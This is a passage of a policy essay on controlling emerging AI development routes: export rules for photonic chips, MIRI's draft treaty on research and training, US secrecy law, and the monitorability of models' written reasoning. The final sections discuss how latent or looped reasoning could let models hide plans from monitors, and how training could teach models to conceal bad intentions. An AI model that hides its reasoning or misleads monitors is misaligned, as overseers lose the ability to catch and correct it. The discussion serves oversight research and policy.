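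This durable wording makes violations hard to detect, because an inspector who finds a fermenter full of bacteria cannot see what they are for. The convention has no inspectors in any case, and the Soviet Union broke it for years. The wording is less ambiguous than a promise about future technology, such as the one in the missile treaty, only because nearly everyone agrees that spreading disease is not a peaceful purpose.

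Purpose does not distinguish one AI development route from another. A photonic processor and an H100 are both meant to run or train AI models cheaply. A ban on computers "intended for hostile use" would allow almost all the development that worries supporters of early controls, since a developer can cause a disaster without meaning to.

Legislators can instead refer to what an AI system can do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would apply equally to a model trained on GPUs, on light-based chips or by a new learning rule, so nobody would have to predict the route. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

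A limit on capability would do less about falling costs. Suppose a photonic processor let a developer train a model as capable as last year's best for a tenth of the price. The most advanced capabilities would not have grown, but many more groups could afford to reach them. The limit could replace some early controls, but it cannot serve as one, because officials cannot test a model until someone has trained it, and by then the route already works.

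The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. If a new route produced a very capable model with little compute, the Commission could therefore act without waiting for new legislation, as long as it knew that the model existed.

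### How limits go out of date

The 1998 Wassenaar list that named optical computers also restricted digital computers above 2,000 Mtops, or million theoretical operations per second. Within a year Apple was selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded that limit, and Apple used this in its advertisements. The American government kept raising its own limit for countries such as China and Russia, from 28,000 Mtops in August 2000 to 190,000 in January 2002.

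GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in December 2000 that the US system for controlling exports of high-performance computers was ineffective. Its performance measure, Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), was out of date, and buyers could avoid any limit by linking many small computers that needed no licence. Raising the limit fixed neither problem. In 2006 the United States replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines as a rate of 64-bit or longer arithmetic.

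Adjusted peak performance suited the scientific supercomputers of its time but not AI, which mostly uses numbers shorter than 64 bits. A chip that computes only in 8 bits scores zero, however fast it is. Even an H100, which can also do 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, scores about 60 at most, below the current limit of 70. TPP fixed this by counting operations on shorter numbers. It will need replacing if chips that compute without bits or without a steady rate of operations ever become competitive.

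Mechanism-based entries last longer because they contain no numerical threshold for technology to surpass, but they can become obsolete without anyone noticing. In its 2018 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed two entries on technology for machine tools "because of the advancement of technology". It added that removals of this kind do not affect the yearly number of licence applications. If so, those entries had already stopped restricting anybody. The same rule dropped robots that could interpret three-dimensional scenes in real time and adjust their programs accordingly, because they were not closely enough connected to military capabilities. That decision might be worth revisiting now that AI models can control robots.

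### Who reviews the list

Wassenaar members review their lists every year, but all 42 must agree to any change. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several European countries therefore wrote national lists, which is why the quantum limit appeared in one country after another. The EU then added quantum computers to its common list in an update dated 14 November 2025, according to University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The latest European update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that it added more integrated circuits and chip-making equipment.

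When members of a group can veto changes to its control list, they can block removals as well as additions. A country that adds an early control through such a group will probably have trouble removing it later, and may prefer to act with a few allies that can all change their lists quickly.

Reviewers also need to know why an entry exists. In 2022 a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish its reasons for the current controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its technical advisers. BIS (2023) replied that it tries to share the background with its advisers, particularly in closed meetings, and encourages them to take a fresh look at controls whatever the original rationale. A fresh look is useful, but without the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger that justified 4A004 has grown, shrunk or disappeared. The missing reasons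 matter more for an early control, because it was justified by a forecast that later evidence could test.

### Expiry dates

American law already has one kind of control that lapses by default. When BIS uses its 2012 power to restrict an unlisted item temporarily, the restriction ends after a year unless officials renew it. BIS renewed its 2020 control on geospatial software in January 2021 and again in January 2022. Renewing a control takes some effort, so officials have to decide that it is still worth having.

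The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the technology changes. If compute requirements fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a fixed compute threshold will be 27 times too high after three years. If they fall tenfold each year, it will be 1,000 times too high. A limit on optical hardware can probably go longer between reviews, because new chips take years to design and manufacture.

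Officials can write some changes in advance. The transistor limit in the foundry rule rises on fixed dates, so officials don't have to write a new rule each time and companies can plan. But a schedule works only for steady trends, and the fear with an unproven route is that it will advance suddenly.

A control with an expiry date might lapse just as the route starts to work. Whether that matters depends on how much a late control could still achieve. A government that let a control on photonic processors lapse could still impose a new one in time to restrict much of the supply. Where late action would be nearly useless, it would be safer to keep the control in force until officials decide to end it, and to require them to publish a decision by a set date.

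### A draft for photonic processors

A rule could name the mechanism to identify the route, then use a number to exempt research devices. For example:

1. *What it covers.* Processors that multiply matrices by passing light through optical devices, and electronics specially designed for them.
2. *What it leaves out.* Devices that only carry data between electronic chips, and telecommunications equipment.
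3. *Minimum score.* A licence is necessary at 4,800 or above. For a core with *N* inputs and *N* outputs, *f* passes a second and inputs from *b*-bit converters, the score is 2*N*²*fb* / 10^12. The scores of all cores in a package count together.
4. *Reports.* Makers tell the government about exports that score between 1,000 and 4,800.
5. *Expiry.* The rule lapses after three years unless officials renew it and publish their reasons, their estimate of the chance that the route will mature and the evidence that would change their minds.

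The processor by Ahmed and colleagues has four 128×128 cores. At half a billion passes a second and 16 bits, it scores 4 × 2 × 128² × (0.5 × 10^9) × 16 / 10^12, or about 1,050, so its makers would only have to report exports. A successor with the same cores, ten times the speed and 8-bit converters would score about 5,240 and need a licence.

Inspectors can check *N* and *b* from the hardware and *f* from a test, and the formula doesn't use the area of the electronics. Designers would also find it hard to cheat the formula by choosing 4-bit converters. A chip could feed in an 8-bit number as two 4-bit halves, which would halve its score, but each multiplication would then take two passes, so its useful speed would also halve.

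The draft assumes a square mesh, but a designer could choose another arrangement, so officials would need a general version that counts multiplications directly. It takes its minimum score of 4,800 from electronic chips, and nobody yet knows whether an optical processor with that score would be as useful as an electronic one. Like every export rule, it would restrict what American companies sell abroad but would not cover a processor that a Chinese company designs, makes and uses at home.

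## Restricting research and training methods

An export rule for photonic processors applies to objects that somebody has to build and ship, whereas a training method is a few pages of mathematics and some code that anyone who has them can copy and pass on.

Secrecy also doesn't stop other people from having the same idea. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept quiet until 1997, but American academics had published the same ideas by 1977. Others can catch up sooner in AI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that in mid-2023 the company saw its first convincing results from training models to reason in words. It released such a model in September 2024 and hid the reasoning,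 partly to prevent distillation. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar ability and described how it had trained it.

### How much compute it takes to prove a method

Researchers can sometimes invent a method on very little hardware. The table gives the compute used in four demonstrations and how long each would take at half speed on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

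| Demonstration | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 48 minutes |
| Agora, trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, 2026 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 38 days |
| Looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters, 2025 | At least 1.2 × 10^23 | About 6 months |
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet, 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 23 months |

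The looped model's figure excludes its repeated passes, so the true figure is higher. A successful run also follows many failed ones, but even a thousand failed runs the size of the first transformer would take only about a month.

The 2017 experiment showed that the transformer translated well, but not how much its advantage would grow with scale. Pachocki writes that meaningful algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". OpenAI has based its strategy on that belief, so Pachocki is not neutral, but the claim fits Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

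Four examples are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that inventing a method takes little compute and showing that it matters for leading models takes a lot. A limit on compute would therefore hinder the second step much more than the first. A laboratory not subject to the limit could still take a published idea and test it at full size. And if a method other than deep learning needed little compute at every stage, the limit would not hinder its invention or its testing.

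### The research articles of the draft treaty

MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as large training runs. It has published two versions of its treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists five kinds of restricted research:

1. better methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or AI more efficient
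2. decentralised training, and training methods suited to consumer hardware
3. approaches to AI other than machine learning
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Every unproven route from photonic chips to predictive coding falls under at least one of these headings.

The version by Scher and colleagues is narrower. It has four headings because approaches other than machine learning move to a general clause. Governments would restrict those approaches only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A new training method counts only if it would "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically" reduce the compute they need. Decentralised training counts if it would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or if its purpose is to evade the compute thresholds. The web draft clearly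 covers Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, but under the narrower wording Google could argue that the method only links its own data centres, which inspectors can easily find.

An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as *controlled* or *banned*. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Neither version assigns any topic to either class, which leaves the most important decision to the division.

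If delay posed a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could redraw the boundary at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. Scher and colleagues propose starting the council with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The web draft gives the council fifteen members, who decide by majority. Either council would act far faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments must agree. Even a quick change would do little against a method that its inventor had already put online.

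Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, under which developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Developers would have to submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Officials would not need to foresee latent reasoning or predictive coding to keep them out. An unfamiliar technique in the code would also be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. The rule would have applied to every run in the table except the original transformer.

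A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are freely available, so governments could no longer stop people from using them but could still try to prevent large modifications.

### Checking on people

Nobody would inspect the code below 10^22 FLOP, so the checks have to focus on people. Each government would set up or designate an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports from anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track their employment. They would also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research. The web draft also calls for tracking researchers'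 whereabouts.

Whistleblowers could get asylum for themselves and their families, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. Scher and colleagues also recommend incentives modelled on those of a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

If the council suspected a site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, up to 20 times a year. The web draft requires only a majority of the council to approve an inspection, but the version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' intelligence services to check on each other anyway.

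Such checks are practical only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. To get this estimate, they added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, which ranged from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. They then roughly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for other companies. Their figures for wider groups are about 70,000 people at the top AI conferences, around a million employees at the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

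Interviewing even the larger groups would be affordable. If each person had one interview a year and each interviewer could conduct 200 a year, interviewing the company staff would take 25 interviewers, the conference-goers 350 and the hardware employees 5,000.

Knowing whom to interview is harder. Contributor lists probably overstate the number of inventors at the companies, because they include people who prepare data or keep the computers running. They also omit researchers at universities and start-ups, where much of the work on unproven routes takes place. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice large secret projects, but concede that an alternative to machine learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Small teams have made major advances before; eight people wrote the transformer paper. The checks are therefore weakest against the research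 that could most undermine a treaty based on counting chips.

The headcount may also matter less in future. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development. Governments would then have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive than monitoring training.

### Objections to a research ban

A ban on methods that "dramatically" reduce compute would be as hard to apply as the gain-of-function rules. Under the treaty, the Research Controls division would rule on doubtful cases, much as the US National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets. That would help a scientist who asks in advance, but the division would be no better than the scientist at predicting whether a small gain at 10^19 FLOP will grow with scale.

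A ban might also stop work that makes AI safer. Pachocki points out that two important safety methods were closely tied to general progress: training models on human feedback and monitoring their written reasoning. The web draft would restrict a more efficient way to train models with readable reasoning, even though it would also improve safety. Officials could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, and researchers could keep studying existing models. Scher and colleagues add that safety research is at an early stage and that a halt would give it time. That argument is stronger for a halt of decades than for one of a few years, when the lost experiments might matter more than the extra time.

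Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track scientists. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries, and argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Vague boundaries make the risk of abuse more serious because penalties might be severe, with one suggestion being that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

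The treaty has no agreed end. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending it, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work, but they leave the details open. They prefer to plan for a long halt because leaders could shorten it later. But under their voting rules, either the United States or China could veto any relaxation, and the other country's only remedy might be to leave the treaty.

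Some countries would probably refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, then impose sanctions. As a last resort, the web draft permits sabotage and military strikes. These measures would work best against a project that needs thousands of chips, and much less well against a new learning rule that runs on a few ordinary computers. A military strike over a suspected algorithm would also be very hard to justify with evidence.

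### What American law allows

The United States could not carry out such a ban under its existing laws. Its export rules exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning research where scientists ordinarily publish the results and have accepted no restrictions on sharing them. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, if the government needs to control federally funded research of this kind, it should do so by classifying the research.

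A company that keeps a training method secret does not qualify for either exemption, so officials could require a licence before it shared the method abroad or with a foreign employee. But the company could usually avoid this requirement by publishing the method. The law therefore gives companies a reason to publish, which nobody can reverse. Export rules also apply only to transfers, so they would not stop an American team from developing a method at home and using it there.

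The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, until officials decided to release it. The rule covered even information that a private citizen worked out without ever seeing a government document, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress could try to pass a similar law for AI, but thousands of people at private companies already know how to train large models, whereas in 1946 most of the relevant knowledge was inside a government programme.

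Nobody knows whether the doctrine is constitutional, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, to stop an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that a mistaken decision to allow it could contribute to nuclear war. While the appeal was pending, a local newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

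Encryption is a closer parallel to AI. Until 1996 the US government controlled most encryption exports under the rules for weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.

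Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can also forbid an inventor to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application. Scher and colleagues report that it has issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography. Similar orders during the Second World War delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. But the orders affect only people who apply for patents, and officials have to issue them before the invention is published. Google filed its first patent application for the transformer in May 2017 and published the design in June, so officials would have had about three weeks to recognise its importance.

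American courts generally accept limits on what people do more readily than limits on what they publish. A law against using unapproved techniques in large training runs would therefore probably survive more easily than a law against describing those techniques. This favours the treaty's approved list over its ban on teaching and publishing.

### Asking developers to keep reasoning readable

A much milder approach is to ask developers to consider a method's risks before they adopt it. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations did this for latent reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper argues that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to catch a model planning something harmful. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through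 the text it writes. Latent reasoning could remove that constraint.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers test how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and use them when deciding what to train or release. For example, a developer might consider whether to proceed with a new design that lacks readable reasoning and, if it released the model, explain the decision in its safety documents. They did not propose a ban, and they warned that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out useful safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

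OpenAI followed several of these recommendations. It published an evaluation of its models in December 2025, and Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data the following April in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker described an "ongoing commitment" at OpenAI not to train directly on the written reasoning of its leading models. Such training might teach a model to hide its bad intentions by rewarding it for reasoning that looks good. The three researchers also promised to report how well new models can control what they write in their reasoning, since a model with that ability could mislead a monitor.

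The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model tested how effective these steps were. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts a September report in *The Information*, based on an anonymous source, that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each word. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who signed the 2025 paper, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth, meaning how many steps it can compute before writing something down, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny the use of loops. When asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same reply.

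Depth is the right thing to measure. A model that runs 40 layers three times takes about as many steps per word as an ordinary model with 120 layers. A ban on loops would forbid only the first, although both can do roughly the same amount of unwritten reasoning. By contrast, the latent-reasoning model that Hao and colleagues tested in 2024 gains depth with every hidden step.

### Whether the laboratories kept to it

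OpenAI says it has tried to keep its promise not to train on written reasoning, and it never promised to avoid looped designs. But Pachocki admits that reasoning is now harder to separate from messages, because models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The company did less well on openness about model design. The public learned of the loops from a leak, and a single figure reveals little about how OpenAI weighed the risk. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper.

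The other laboratories' disclosures are incomplete too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether a model's reasoning reads naturally, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, how often monitors catch misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. Pressure to report is greater in Europe because the EU's code of practice has developers file such evaluations with the AI Office, according to Constantin.

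Avoiding latent reasoning might not be enough to keep models readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that some design changes and ordinary progress in predicting text both improve a model's ability to reason without writing. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in the British government's pre-release tests of models. A commitment that covered only new designs would therefore at best slow the decline in monitorability.

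Training might reverse some of it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more useful to monitors, but it is unclear whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Using this objective would also conflict with OpenAI's rule against training on the reasoning, the kind of trade-off predicted in the 2025 paper.

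A rule could instead require that monitors can catch a model's misbehaviour, whatever its design. In a discussion of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a commenter objects that a company would then judge the evidence after paying to train the model, when the pressure to release it is greatest. A limit on depth avoids this problem because developers know a model's depth before training, but it would miss the effect of better text prediction. A depth limit could therefore apply before training and a monitoring test before release. Both rules would need outside checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes one kind, in which companies report externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

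Companies will be more willing to accept such limits if keeping reasoning readable reduces performance only slightly. A researcher who worked on *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this reduction the "monitorability tax" in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*. After finishing that project, the researcher still thought readable reasoning was probably worth preserving but was less sure that policy could preserve it, partly because nobody knew how large the tax would be.
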